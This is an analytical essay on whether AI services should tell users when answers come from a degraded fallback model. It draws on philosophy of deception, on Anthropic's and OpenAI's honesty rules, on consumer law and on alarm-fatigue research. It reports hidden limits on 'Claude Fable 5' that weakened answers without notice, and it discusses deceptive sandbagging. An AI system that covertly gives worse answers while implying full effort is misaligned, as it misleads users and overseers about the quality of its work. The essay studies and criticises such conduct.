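Where the EU's high-risk rules don't apply, whether an AI system should tell users about a fallback depends mostly on general standards of honesty. Philosophers, AI developers and lawmakers have each tried to define these standards.

### Lying, misleading and withholding

*Lying and Deception* summarizes the standard philosophical definition, on which you lie if you say something you believe to be false with the intent to deceive. Some philosophers, including Thomas Carson, don't think lying requires the intent to deceive. Carson describes a frightened witness who denies seeing a crime, although everyone in court knows the witness saw it. The witness deceives nobody but still seems to be lying. Carson's definition instead requires the speaker to vouch for the truth of the false statement.

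Both definitions require a statement. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), James Mahon concludes that nobody can lie by omission. But silence counts as a statement if people have agreed to treat it as a signal. For example, if a company promises to display a message whenever its assistant switches models, showing no message amounts to a statement that the usual model is answering.

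Announcing only some fallbacks can be more misleading than announcing none. Claude Fable 5 displayed notices for its other restrictions, so an AI researcher who saw no notice had some reason to think that Fable was answering in full.

A true statement can also mislead. In his 1975 essay "Logic and Conversation", Paul Grice imagines a teacher writing a reference for a student who has applied for a philosophy job. The teacher mentions only the student's excellent English and regular attendance. Grice argues that we normally assume speakers are cooperating, which includes giving as much information as the conversation needs. A reader who assumes this will conclude that the student is bad at philosophy, even though the teacher doesn't say so. Grice called this kind of implied message an implicature. The teacher could cancel it by adding a sentence.

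Jennifer Saul argues that misleading people is not, in general, morally better than lying to them. In one of her examples, a man who wants to kill a guest with a severe peanut allergy cooks with peanut oil. When the guest asks about peanuts, he truthfully replies that he didn't put any in. So a company can't defend a silent fallback just by pointing out that every word on the screen was true.

Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan's 1977 article "The Intent to Deceive" distinguishes eight ways of deceiving someone. The deceiver can either contribute to one of four effects on the person's beliefs or let it happen. The table applies their scheme to hypothetical fallbacks. On their account, each example is deception only if the company intends the effect.

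| Effect on the customer | The company contributes | The company lets it happen |
|---|---|---|
| Gains a false belief | It makes a stored answer look newly written | A reseller promises "always the best model", and the company doesn't object |
| Keeps a false belief | It displays the usual model's name during a fallback | It doesn't correct a customer who assumes the usual model is answering |
| Loses a true belief | It removes a notice while the fallback is still active | The notice scrolls off the screen |
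| Never gains a true belief | It deletes the switch from the customer's records | It doesn't mention the switch |

Philosophers disagree about the last row because some hold that deception has to produce a false belief, not merely prevent a true one. Mahon surveys this dispute in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. *Joseph Ellin's Definition of Lying* quotes Ellin's view that deliberately withholding information is deception if it misleads someone into a false conclusion.

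Carson's test is whether the person had a right to expect the information. If a tax adviser knows about an exemption that would save a client a lot of money and keeps quiet, the adviser deceives the client, who reasonably assumes there is nothing more to claim. A stranger on a bus who kept quiet about the same exemption presumably wouldn't be deceiving anyone.

### An argument for disclosure

These distinctions suggest an argument that silent fallbacks are deceptive:

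1. An output in the usual form implies that the system made it in the usual way.
2. During a fallback, this is false.
3. The difference is material.
4. The company knows about the switch and could disclose it.
5. Knowingly leaving someone with a false belief that you caused is deceptive.

The argument is about the company, not the language model, which normally gets no information about the switch. If all five premises are true, the company needs a good reason not to disclose the switch, but each premise is true only in some cases.

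### What an ordinary-looking answer implies

One objection is that users have no beliefs about the method a system uses. Most people who use Bing have never wondered how many documents its ranking model evaluates, so a change in that number can't make any of their beliefs false.

People can rely on something they have never thought about. Someone who has used a translation app for a year has learned roughly how far to trust it, and applies that experience to every new sentence. To this person, a translation in the usual form implies that it is about as reliable as usual.

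If the implied claim is about reliability rather than method, the first premise becomes more plausible but the second becomes less so. Many regular users believe the claim about reliability, while few believe the one about method. But the claim about method is false in every fallback, and the claim about reliability is false only if the fallback is noticeably worse. Bing's mildest degraded states lower relevance by less than 0.1 points, so a user who assumes the results are about as relevant as usual is right. Both premises must be about the same claim, so it would be a mistake to defend the first using reliability and the second using method.

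New users don't yet know what is usual for the system, though advertising may have given them expectations. If the screen names a model that didn't produce the answer, the label is false regardless of what the output implies.

Another objection is that every output is approximate. A translator with plenty of time still paraphrases, and a language model can be wrong however long it runs. But users assume only that outputs are about as good as before, not that they are perfect. A kitchen scale accurate to within one gram is approximate too, but if a weak battery makes it accurate only to within 20 grams and the display looks the same, it will mislead its owner. The objection does hold for services whose quality varies so much between answers that users have no usual standard to rely on.

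The wording of an answer can also disclose that it is rough. In another of Grice's examples, someone asks where a friend lives and is told "Somewhere in the South of France," which implies that the speaker doesn't know which town. Similarly, a navigation app that runs out of time and displays "20 to 30 minutes" shows that its estimate is rough, whereas "23 minutes" would imply precision that the estimate lacks. The wording therefore partly discloses a fallback that makes an answer less specific, but not one that only makes it less accurate.

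Finally, people who choose a live service arguably accept approximation, but only the kinds they know about. Anyone who follows a lecture through live captions, when a full transcript will be available the next day, expects some mistakes and missing asides, but may not realize that the captions could lose every qualification whenever the speaker hurries. And people who type a question into a search engine haven't chosen speed over quality, because nobody offered them the choice.

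### When the difference is material

Suppose that checking an answer costs the user c, that an error they miss costs L, and that a check catches every error. If the answer has a probability p of being wrong, checking is worthwhile when p × L is greater than c, or when p is greater than c/L. A fallback raises p, but it changes what a sensible user does only if

normal error rate < c/L < fallback error rate

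In the earlier example, the error rates were 5 and 20 per cent and a check took one minute. The table shows how the result depends on how serious an error is.

| Cost of a missed error | c/L | Check a normal answer? | Check a fallback answer? | Is the fallback material? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 33% | No | No | No |
| 10 minutes | 10% | No | Yes | Yes |
| 60 minutes | 1.7% | Yes | Yes | No |

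With these figures, the fallback is material when an error wastes between 5 and 20 minutes. If the fallback were wrong only 6 per cent of the time, the range would shrink to between about 17 and 20 minutes, and the fallback would matter to very few people.

Surprisingly, the last row means that a fallback can be immaterial when the stakes are high, because a careful user would be checking everything anyway. A company shouldn't rely much on this, because many users who ought to check everything don't, and others can't. A patient who doesn't speak the doctor's language can't verify an interpreter's sentence, and can only ask again, wait for somebody better or decide not to rely on it. Knowing about a fallback might well change which of these the patient chooses.

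The company rarely knows how much an error would harm a particular person. It can only judge what would matter to a reasonable user of the product or a reasonable person asking that kind of question.

### What the company knows

Employees designed the switch to stored answers, and the software can record each time it happens, so it would be odd for the company to plead ignorance, even though no employee knows that a particular customer got a stored answer at 10:15. That excuse would be no better if the company had chosen not to keep records.

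The premise is weaker when several companies are involved, because a developer can tell users about a supplier's switch to a smaller model only if the supplier discloses it first.

Sometimes a notice is possible but useless, as when a single camera frame arrives late in a car. Notices also burden users, which can justify leaving one out, but that burden doesn't change what users believe without the notice.

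### Deception that nobody intends

Most philosophers who have written about deception, including Chisholm and Feehan, hold that it has to be intentional. The engineers who designed Bing's shortcuts wanted results to arrive on time, and they probably didn't want users to believe anything in particular about the ranking. Ellin allows for inadvertent deception, but he thinks deliberate deception requires wanting someone to draw a false conclusion.

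One test for intent is whether the plan would still work if users knew about it. Bing's shortcuts would save just as much computing if Microsoft announced them all. By contrast, the hidden limits on Fable 5 worked partly because users couldn't tell which answers the limits affected, which made the boundaries harder to probe. PACE's simulated streaming is a borderline case, because it would work equally well with informed customers if its purpose is technical, but not if its purpose is to make a stored answer seem new.

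A company that passes this test can still be at fault. Once it learns from complaints or its own research that customers mistake fallback answers for normal ones, it knowingly leaves them with a false belief that its product caused. On Carson's view, whether this is deception or just negligence depends on what the customers had a right to expect. A company that sells access to a named model gives customers clear reason to expect that model to answer. People who use a free search engine have much less reason to expect a report on how thoroughly it ranked their results. In that case, a silent fallback only withholds information, which can still be wrong if it leads to harm.

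### Whether a standing notice is enough

A company could reply that its terms of use cancel the implication by warning that answers may be approximate. This is a good reply to the charge of secrecy, at least if people read the notice. But the notice does less to correct anyone's belief about a particular answer. If a bakery prints "may contain nuts" on everything it sells, the label is honest, but a customer with an allergy can't use it to choose between two loaves.

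A standing notice works better when users can predict the fallback from it. For example, "On weekday evenings, a smaller model answers most questions" would let someone with a difficult question wait until morning. A standing notice may also be enough when a more specific one would be useless, as with the late camera frames.

### Three cases

The table applies the premises to three hypothetical outputs, with the first premise read as a claim about reliability.

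| Premise | An old price given as current | A condensed sentence in casual chat | A dropped "not" in medical interpreting |
|---|---|---|---|
| The output implies the usual reliability | Yes | Weakly | Yes |
| That is false | Yes | Rarely | Yes |
| The difference is material | Yes | Rarely | Yes |
| The company knows and could disclose it | It knows the answer's age | It knows the app condensed something | It knows about the switch, but not the missing word |
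| Silence is deceptive | Yes, if old prices are often wrong | No | Yes, if the company knows the fallback is riskier |

A showroom robot tells a customer that today's discount is 10 per cent, but the discount ended an hour ago. The statement is false, so the case doesn't depend on anything the robot implied. On the standard definition it isn't a lie, because nobody at the company believes the answer is false. But one of Grice's rules for conversation is not to say things without adequate evidence, and an hour-old record is poor evidence of a price that may change at any time.

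The customer would be misled in the same way if the robot had used the stored answer on a quiet morning, when there was no fallback. A rule that required disclosure only for fallbacks would not cover many old prices.

Two friends are using a translation app to plan dinner. One suggests "that Italian place on the corner, the one with the green door, where we ate in May", and the app leaves out the corner and the door. This isn't dishonest, because the other friend still knows which restaurant it is, and people who chat this way expect to get the gist. It would be dishonest if the app had dropped "but only if your sister can come". Before a company decides that condensing needs no notice, it should have evidence that its software keeps such conditions.

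Suppose a doctor says "Do not take this with your heart medicine", but the software relaying the message drops the "not", and the patient hears "Take this with your heart medicine." The software has recorded a switch to a faster model but hasn't detected the missing word. The company may be concealing a higher risk of errors, but it isn't concealing this error, because it doesn't know about it.

Suppose the usual method reverses the meaning of one sentence in 2,000 and the fallback reverses one in 200. Over a conversation of 100 sentences, the chance of at least one reversal rises from about 5 per cent to 39 per cent. The doctor and the patient would both want to know, because the patient could repeat the instructions back or the doctor could call a human interpreter. In many settings, a human interpreter would have a duty to report such difficulties. Silence would be deceptive by Carson's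 standard, because people expect an interpreter to speak up. But a notice wouldn't make a 39 per cent risk acceptable, so the software should ask the doctor to pause instead of falling back.

### The developers' own rules

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published honesty rules for their models. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) says Claude should be helpful while avoiding unsafe, unethical or deceptive actions. Its standard of honesty, which Mowshowitz quotes in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, is stricter than many people's and rules out even the white lies that many consider polite, such as claiming to love a disappointing gift. Anthropic does not make honesty an absolute rule, but wants it to work almost like one.

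Under the constitution, Claude should also either do its best on a task or make clear where it is falling short. It should avoid "deceptively sandbagging", which means deliberately giving a worse answer while implying that it is the best Claude can do. Claude does not have to give its reasons. If it fell back to an approximation, it would have to say that the answer is rougher than usual, but would not have to explain that the servers were busy.

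A small model that takes over during a surge in traffic isn't sandbagging, because it is performing as well as it can. The rule applies more directly when the model itself has instructions to hurry. If it skips a check it would normally make, it has the information to tell the user so.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025 edition) defines lying more broadly than Mahon does, to include "lying by omission", which is deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding of the truth. Under the spec, models should also be forthright about their abilities and actions, especially "anything a reasonable user might find surprising or consequential". This standard is close to the definition of a material fact, and a switch to a much weaker model would often meet it.

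A separate guideline recommends expressing uncertainty whenever it would or should influence what the user does. OpenAI lists outdated information and limits on the model's reasoning among the causes of uncertainty, but not a shortage of computing time.

The Spec's honesty rule is a default that a developer can override with explicit instructions. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer wants to hide that its chatbot, Fred, is based on GPT-4. When a user asks about this, the approved reply is that Fred isn't sure. Presumably, a developer could also tell a model not to mention fallbacks, although OpenAI warns that misleading people with its models may break its usage policies.

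OpenAI also describes something close to a silent fallback in ChatGPT. When a conversation gets too long for the model to process, the software removes part of it, keeping the newest and most relevant information. OpenAI acknowledges that users may not be aware of this, but the passage doesn't require anyone to tell them. The cause is length rather than time pressure, so this isn't a fallback in the sense used here, but it could mislead a user in the same way.

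In October 2026, OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec around five values, as it announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. One of them is honesty and transparency, which means being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about, according to *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026). *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of the rules are still defaults that users and developers can change. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the two editions and finds them similar in philosophy and practice.

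KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) explains that, under an addition to the Spec, users should never have to wonder whether they would have got a better answer without personalization, and the model should answer questions about its use of context fully and correctly. A user could just as reasonably wonder whether the answer would have been better an hour later, when fewer people were online. To cover fallbacks, OpenAI would only have to extend the principle from personalization to computing time. But the model could follow it only if the serving software signaled the switch to approximation, and OpenAI admits that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec.

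### Whether those rules bind the software

Both documents are mainly about how a model should behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Spec as the company's "formal framework for model behavior". The serving software triggers the fallback, and nobody trains that software on either document. Read narrowly, the rules would therefore allow a company to alter a model's answers in ways forbidden to the model itself.

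*Notes on Inference Integrity*, by the research organization Forethought, uses the hidden limits on Fable 5, which Anthropic soon reversed, to show that a deployed system can be less open than its model was trained to be. Anthropic aimed to train Claude to be open about giving less than its best, but separate software was set up to weaken some of its answers without telling anyone. Forethought considers this plausibly contrary to Claude's constitution. Similar software could make an honest model less honest on sensitive questions, or treat members of one political party differently, and outsiders would find it very hard to detect.

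Forethought proposes two remedies. Companies could pledge not to use undisclosed software that degrades or alters answers under certain conditions, and employees could then blow the whistle on violations. Companies could also apply their rules to the whole system, either by declaring that the existing document covers every deployment or by writing a separate "system spec".

Forethought's proposed pledge is aimed at deliberate manipulation, but it would also cover switching to a smaller model when traffic surges, since that also makes answers worse under certain conditions. The pledge would require prominent disclosure, and Forethought specifically rules out disclosing the switch only in a little-known part of a model's documentation. Forethought concedes that such pledges would offer only weak protection until outsiders could verify them.

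In the 2025 Spec, OpenAI commits itself to further transparency when it adapts its models' behavior in significant ways, for example through system messages. The commitment covers its own consumer products, such as ChatGPT, and OpenAI only encourages other developers to do the same. According to Mowshowitz, the principles that include this commitment did not change in 2026. Switching to a model that behaves differently arguably changes the behavior that users see, though OpenAI could respond that the commitment is about the rules its models follow, not how much computing they get.

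The narrow reading is hard to defend morally. People read these documents to find out whether they can trust the answers they get, and they can't tell whether a weak answer came from the model's choice or from the software around it. If it would be dishonest for Claude to give a worse answer while implying it was doing its best, Anthropic can't make that honest by having another program do it.

### Misleading omissions in consumer law

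Consumer law comes closer to covering the whole system, because it applies to the company no matter which program gave the answer. Regulators in the EU and the US also don't have to prove that anyone intended to deceive.

Article 7 of the EU's 2005 Unfair Commercial Practices Directive covers misleading omissions. A company may not leave out material information that the average consumer needs for an informed "transactional decision" if the omission is likely to lead the consumer to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made. Providing the information unclearly or too late also counts as an omission.

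Transactional decisions are mainly about whether to buy, pay for or keep a product, and on what terms. The EU's Court of Justice has interpreted the term broadly enough to include the decision to enter a shop. The European Commission's 2021 guidance also includes the decision to continue using an online service.

This test of materiality is still narrower than asking whether a fact would change how someone relies on an answer. Article 7 might not cover an unannounced fallback if knowing about it would have led a programmer to check some code more carefully, but not to cancel the subscription or stop using the tool. A subscriber who pays for a named model and gets a smaller one every evening has a much better case, since many people would cancel or ask for a refund. The old price in the showroom is an even simpler case, because the directive separately prohibits false information about prices.

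Regulators have to consider how little space or time a medium offers and what else the company has done to inform people. A voice assistant might therefore be able to put the details in its app instead of reading them aloud.

An amendment that EU countries had to apply from September 27, 2026 also bars companies from withholding the fact that a software update will make a digital service work less well. This could cover some permanent downgrades, but it is unlikely to cover a ten-minute fallback, because that is not really an update.

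Under its 1983 policy statement, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) treats an omission as deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choice of a product or their conduct regarding it. "Conduct" could include checking an answer, so this test may cover the programmer whom the European test leaves out. The FTC presumes that claims about health and safety are material. It also warns that fine print may not correct a misleading impression, so disclosing the fallback only in the terms of use may not be enough.

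But the FTC doesn't treat every silence as deceptive. In 1984 it decided a case against International Harvester, which had not adequately warned customers that its tractors could spray hot fuel at anyone who opened the tank while the engine was hot. The FTC called this a "pure omission" because the silence didn't imply anything in particular, and reasoned that no seller could correct every mistaken idea a buyer might have. It found the company's conduct unfair rather than deceptive, since the injuries were serious, owners couldn't reasonably have avoided them, and a warning would have cost little by comparison.

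A company that doesn't disclose its fallback could make the same defense, that an ordinary-looking answer implies nothing about how the system produced it. The defense would probably fail if the company had advertised a particular model, because silence about the fallback would make the advertisement a half-truth. It also would not protect the maker of a medical interpreting app from a charge of unfairness if the maker knew that its fallback reversed the meaning of far more sentences, and patients were harmed because nobody had told them or their doctors.

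## When should a notice be given, and in what form?

The FTC found International Harvester at fault partly because a warning would have cost so little. A fallback notice can be harder to give, because it often has to appear while the system is short of time and the user is busy. A live translator doesn't have the two seconds it takes to speak a five-word notice. Notices also interrupt people, and become less effective when people see them often. Most of the evidence on interruption and repetition comes from alarms in control rooms, hospitals and cockpits.

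### What false alarms do

In *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014), students ran a simulated chemical plant. They did mental arithmetic while an alarm system inspected about six containers a minute. When the system showed a red light, they had five seconds to send the container back or let it pass. The alarms were right 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent of the time, depending on which of five groups the student was in.

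In the first experiment, the 56 students had no way to check an alarm. By the second half, those whose alarms were 90 per cent false responded to only about 16 per cent of them, while those whose alarms were right at least 70 per cent of the time responded to nearly all. Psychologists call this loss of response to unreliable alarms the cry-wolf effect. It can be sensible, since a student in the worst group who ignored every alarm would be right nine times out of ten and have more time for arithmetic. In a real plant, though, the one true alarm might matter more than the nine false ones combined.

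The effect almost disappeared in the second experiment, in which 80 students could check an alarm by spending about eight seconds away from the arithmetic. Even when 90 per cent of the alarms were false, they checked most of them. Lengthening the check to about 14 seconds made little difference. But when the researchers added a third task, the students with the worst alarms again ignored most of them. Checking also took time from the arithmetic. Students in the three groups with the least reliable alarms completed about 61 sums on average, compared with 75 when checking was impossible.

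Most of the answers a fallback notice marks will be fine, even when the system really did switch methods. If only 10 per cent are wrong, users will be much like the students with the worst alarms. These experiments suggest that a notice can still work if checking is easy and the user isn't too busy. But the students earned more for good decisions and took part only briefly, so it's unclear whether people would keep checking for months.

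All five groups used equally sensitive alarm systems, which caught 80 per cent of the faulty containers and gave a false alarm for 40 per cent of the good ones. Only the share of faulty containers, b, differed:

share of alarms that are right = 0.8b / (0.8b + 0.4(1 − b))

Two-thirds of the alarms are correct if half the containers are faulty, but only about a tenth are correct if 5 per cent are faulty. A detector that looks for errors in an assistant's answers could therefore lose credibility as the assistant improves. A fallback notice avoids part of this problem because it reports a switch that the software has recorded.

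Missed alarms make people distrust the system when it gives no alarm. In the second experiment, students checked almost none of the containers with a green light when 2 per cent of them were faulty, but about 40 per cent of them when 7 per cent were faulty. A service that fails to announce some of its fallbacks could similarly lead its users to check everything, which would defeat the purpose of selective notices.

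### How warnings wear out

*Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time* examines the problem using 210 hours of video of 36 nurses in a children's hospital. Of the alarms about patients' conditions, only 12.9 per cent needed action in intensive care and 1 per cent on an ordinary ward. The table shows a statistical model's estimates of how long nurses outside the room took to respond to potentially critical alarms.

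| Needless alarms for the same patient in the past two hours | Response time, intensive care | Response time, ward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 29 | 2.8 minutes | 7.7 minutes |
| 30 to 79 | 5.3 minutes | 11.5 minutes |
| 80 or more | 8.5 minutes | 15.6 minutes |

The needless alarms may have slowed the nurses, but the model didn't adjust for how busy they were or how ill their patients were. Bonafide, Localio and Holmes (2017), in *Video analysis of factors associated with response time to physiologic monitor alarms*, also found that fewer than 1 per cent of alarms needed action, and that the average response took more than ten minutes. The review *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses* cites a study in which 93 per cent of nurses said that alarm fatigue led to alarms being silenced or ignored. Such figures are hard to compare because researchers have no agreed definition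 of alarm fatigue, as *Alarm fatigue in healthcare* points out.

People get used to warnings on a screen too. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues scanned people's brains and found that activity in visual areas dropped sharply the second time a warning appeared. People might still heed a warning that triggers less brain activity, so in *Tuning out security warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) also measured behavior. For three weeks, 102 students downloaded phone apps after reading a warning about what each app could do. They were told to reject apps with certain dangerous permissions, such as permission to delete their photos.

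The students saw only about five warnings a day, but they followed them much less often over the weeks. Compliance fell more slowly and stayed high among students whose warnings kept changing appearance. BYU Marriott School of Business' *Paying Attention to Notifications* (2018) puts the improvement at 20 per cent. Varying the appearance suits a rare notice that asks for a decision, but it would be a poor choice for a mark showing that a fallback is active, because users need to recognize that mark at a glance.

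### Warnings on AI answers

Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Nudges*, tested warnings in ordinary chatbot use. They had 45 frequent users of ChatGPT or Claude install a browser extension that sent each answer to another language model, usually from a different company. This model checked the answer for problems such as invented facts and overconfidence. The extension hid the results for the first week, then showed a colored label under each answer for the second. In the second week it flagged about 44 per cent of answers.

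All but one participant said that it made them more aware of possible harms. Of the warnings they rated, participants called 67 per cent helpful, although the researchers paid them for giving ratings. Their behavior changed much less. They asked for a source, checked a fact or challenged the chatbot after 8.7 per cent of the hidden warnings and 10.8 per cent of the visible ones, a difference that was not statistically significant.

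Participants also reported looking for alternative viewpoints less often while the labels were visible. Some said they felt more comfortable trusting answers that had no warning. The study had no separate control group, so a change in what people used the chatbot for could explain part of this. Still, the extension displayed "No issues detected" in green under unflagged answers, which may have made people less careful. A system that labels fallback answers should not show a similar green message under its other answers, because an answer from the full method can also be wrong.

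Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, asked 52 people to rate short texts about finance, medicine and AI that had a disclaimer at the top, at the bottom or not at all. The disclaimer's position had no significant effect on how much people said it influenced them. But they rated its influence at an average of 3.12 out of 5 even when there was no disclaimer, compared with 3.40 when it was in bold at the end, so these ratings are poor evidence about where to put a notice.

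Wording had little effect in at least one experiment. Li, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of Reliability, Its Framing and Error Bias on Trust*, put 30 people in a simulated self-driving car in fog. Before each drive, a message gave either the car's chance of success or its chance of failure. At an intersection, the car suggested braking or driving on, and participants had seven seconds to decide. When 100, 75 and 50 per cent of suggestions were right, participants followed 100, 76 and 52 per cent of suggestions, respectively. The choice of wording made no significant difference.

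However, participants had little need of the message because they could see whether a pedestrian was there, and they made the right decision about 98 per cent of the time. Someone who reads a translated sentence and can't read the original might pay more attention to how a notice describes the risk.

### Stronger and weaker warnings

Designers can also grade warnings by how likely a problem is. In *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk compared three versions of an alarm system in a study of 44 students. Every version gave 68 alerts in 100 trials, and the students could not check the alerts.

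| System | Alert | Share of alerts that were right | Students' responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| One level | Red | 43% | 38 of 68 |
| Two levels | Red | 88% | 16 of 16 |
| | Yellow | 29% | 12 of 52 |
| Three levels | Red | 88% | 16 of 16 |
| | Amber | 50% | 12 of 18 |
| | Yellow | 18% | 1 of 34 |

Students made fewer wrong decisions with graded alerts, mainly because they took less unnecessary action. They did not miss significantly fewer real problems. They also ignored nearly all the yellow alerts in the three-level system, so a system without them might have worked as well. In four experiments on cockpit alerts, Colcombe found that setting a low alert threshold still hurt pilots' performance on their other tasks, even when the alerts were graded.

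A designer who adds a mild fallback notice should therefore expect people to ignore it most of the time. That is fine if the notice is for the few who want it, but not if safety depends on people heeding it.

### When a notice is worth its cost

The earlier test of materiality assumed that checking catches every error. A more realistic rule allows for errors that slip through. Suppose a share p of answers are wrong, each error costs the user L, and a warned user catches a share s of the errors. Displaying the notice and doing the extra checking costs c per answer. The notice then saves p × s × L per answer on average, so it is worth giving when

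p > c / (s × L)

If users catch 80 per cent of errors, an error costs €50, and the notice and checking together cost €0.50, a notice is worth giving when the chance of an error is above 0.50/(0.8 × 50), or 1.25 per cent.

| Answer | Error rate | Cost of an error | Average saving before costs | Net benefit of a notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1% | €50 | €0.40 | −€0.10 |
| Fallback | 10% | €50 | €4.00 | €3.50 |
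| Normal, from a weaker system | 2% | €50 | €0.80 | €0.30 |
| Fallback, in small talk | 10% | €0.50 | €0.04 | −€0.46 |

A system with a normal error rate of 1 per cent should give a notice only during a fallback, while one with a normal rate of 2 per cent should give one at all times. In small talk, the error rate that would justify a notice is 125 per cent, so a notice would never be worthwhile, even if every answer were wrong.

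The company doesn't need a precise figure for L. With the same values of s and c, a notice is worth giving during a fallback if an error costs more than €6.25, and on a normal answer only if it costs more than €62.50. If the cost is between those amounts, the company should warn only during fallbacks.

The advice to warn at all times depends on people continuing to pay attention. Suppose the weaker system gives 100 answers, ten of them from a fallback. If users check every answer that has a notice, constant warnings bring a net benefit of 10 × €3.50 + 90 × €0.30 = €62, while warnings on the fallbacks alone bring €35. But if constant warnings lead people to check only half the answers, chosen at random, the savings and costs are both halved, and the net benefit drops to €31, less than selective notices bring. Constant warnings are better only if people keep checking at least 57 per cent of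 the answers, and the research on repeated warnings gives reason to doubt that they will.

### What the rule leaves out

The rule adds up benefits and drawbacks, so it gives no weight to consent. A patient may want to know that a simpler program is translating a diagnosis even if the notice wouldn't reduce the expected number of errors, because they might prefer to wait for a human interpreter.

The rule can also be unfair to people who rely on a system more heavily than others do. Suppose an error costs 99 users €1 each and one user €401. The average is €5, which gives a threshold of 12.5 per cent, so under the rule a fallback that is wrong 10 per cent of the time needs no notice. On average, omitting the notice saves each of the 99 users €0.42 but costs the other user nearly €32. A setting that lets people ask for more notices would help if those who need it can find it.

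When the user cannot detect an error, s is zero, and the rule never justifies a notice, however high the error rate. Yet these errors may be the most dangerous. The rule also treats a notice only as a reason to check, so it ignores other responses, such as the patient's choice to wait for an interpreter.

### Choosing a form

| Form | Best suited to | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting status mark | A fallback that continues for minutes | Doesn't identify the affected answers |
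| Tone | A user who must act within seconds | Interrupts without explaining |
| Hedge inside the sentence | An immediate answer with one doubtful detail | People may take it for a habit of speech |
| Later correction | A full result that arrives before the user acts | Comes too late for some users |
| Request to slow down | A conversation in which the speaker can pause | Doesn't work in a live broadcast |
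| Offer of a slower, full answer | A soft deadline | Adds to the load if many people accept |
| Log for later review | A hard deadline too short for anyone to react | Helps only if somebody reads it |

A status mark on a screen takes little more than a glance to read, but it shouldn't flicker. If a service falls back for three seconds in every ten, a mark that followed each switch would come on six times a minute. The designer could keep it lit until a full minute has passed without a fallback, though it would then cover many normal answers as well. If 1 per cent of normal answers and 10 per cent of fallback answers are wrong, and three answers in ten come from the fallback, 3.7 per cent of the answers under the mark would be wrong, which is still well above the 1.25 per cent threshold.

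A spoken notice takes time and attention away from the message. At 150 words a minute, adding "roughly" takes 0.4 seconds, while a five-word notice takes two seconds. The word is useful only if the assistant saves it for real doubt. A tone can be shorter than a sentence, but Colcombe found that sounds quickly draw attention to the alert and away from whatever else a person is doing, so a tone is a bad way to mark each shortened sentence in a lecture. For a conversation through a translation app, a request to slow down is better because it can prevent the fallback altogether.

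The same property makes a tone useful in a car when the driver has to take over. If the car has lost some capability but the driver doesn't need to act at once, an indicator that stays on the dashboard is enough. The system should report a late camera frame only to the planning software and the log. Logging doesn't burden the user, so there is little reason not to log every fallback, whether in the manufacturer's records or in something like Schmalbach's route receipts.

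A later correction works well for text when the full method finishes a few seconds after the rough one. The software can replace the doubtful words and highlight the change, so the reader doesn't have to compare two versions. A correction is less useful for a spoken instruction such as "turn left here", which the listener may already have followed. Companies should therefore judge corrections by how many users receive them before acting, rather than by how quickly the software produces them.

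Offering the full answer can be better than asking people to check the rough one. In the €50 example, a warned user who checks a fallback answer still loses €1.50 on average, €0.50 from the notice and checking and €1 from missed errors. A user who leaves a normal answer unchecked loses €0.50, so waiting for one is better if the delay costs the user less than €1. Waiting also helps people who couldn't have found the error themselves.

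If the system fell back because it was busy, a notice that offers an immediate retry can make the overload worse. If 30 per cent of answers lead to a retry, and the same share of retries lead to another, total traffic rises to 1/(1 − 0.3), or about 1.43 times its original level. It would be better to offer to queue the question and send the full answer when there is capacity.

### Practical objections

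Notices could help attackers who flood a service with requests by revealing when the flood begins to have an effect. Slow responses often reveal this anyway, but brownout keeps response times steady, so a notice could give an attacker new information. The company can limit this by stating only that it used a simpler method, without giving the load or the cause. Withholding notices offers limited protection, because attackers can also learn a good deal by comparing answers at different times.

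The objection is stronger when the fallback weakens a security check. If a bank's fraud detector examined payments less thoroughly under load, thieves could use a live public notice to time their fraud. The bank should inform its own staff immediately and auditors afterward. Better still, it could hold suspicious payments until the full check can run, so it would have no weakened check to disclose.

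Honest companies also have reason to worry about competitors, because if two assistants fall back equally often and only one discloses it, customers may conclude that one is worse. Elangovan and colleagues' results are somewhat reassuring. After a week of visible warnings, participants lowered their estimates of how often chatbots were correct, but their overall trust fell only from 3.27 to 3.20 out of 5. Most said they had become more cautious and still found AI useful.

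But those warnings came from an outside tool and applied to both chatbots, so neither company looked worse for being open. The remedy is to hold competitors to the same standard and test whether they meet it. Until then, an honest company may do best to start with business customers, who can ask every supplier for the same records before they buy.

Finally, a company might use notices to shift responsibility to its users. In the €50 example, a fallback answer costs even a warned user €1 more than a normal one. If the company could have provided enough computing power for €0.20 an answer, it saves €0.20 while the user loses €1, and a notice doesn't justify that. Before relying on a notice, the company should decide whether the fallback is acceptable, counting the user's losses as well as its own savings. It should also remain responsible for errors it could have prevented more cheaply than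 the user could catch them.

Having warned users is an especially weak defense for products that people use while doing something else. In Manzey and colleagues' experiments, people checked even very unreliable alarms until they had too much other work. A driver in traffic or a nurse with four patients may understand a notice and still have no time to act on it.
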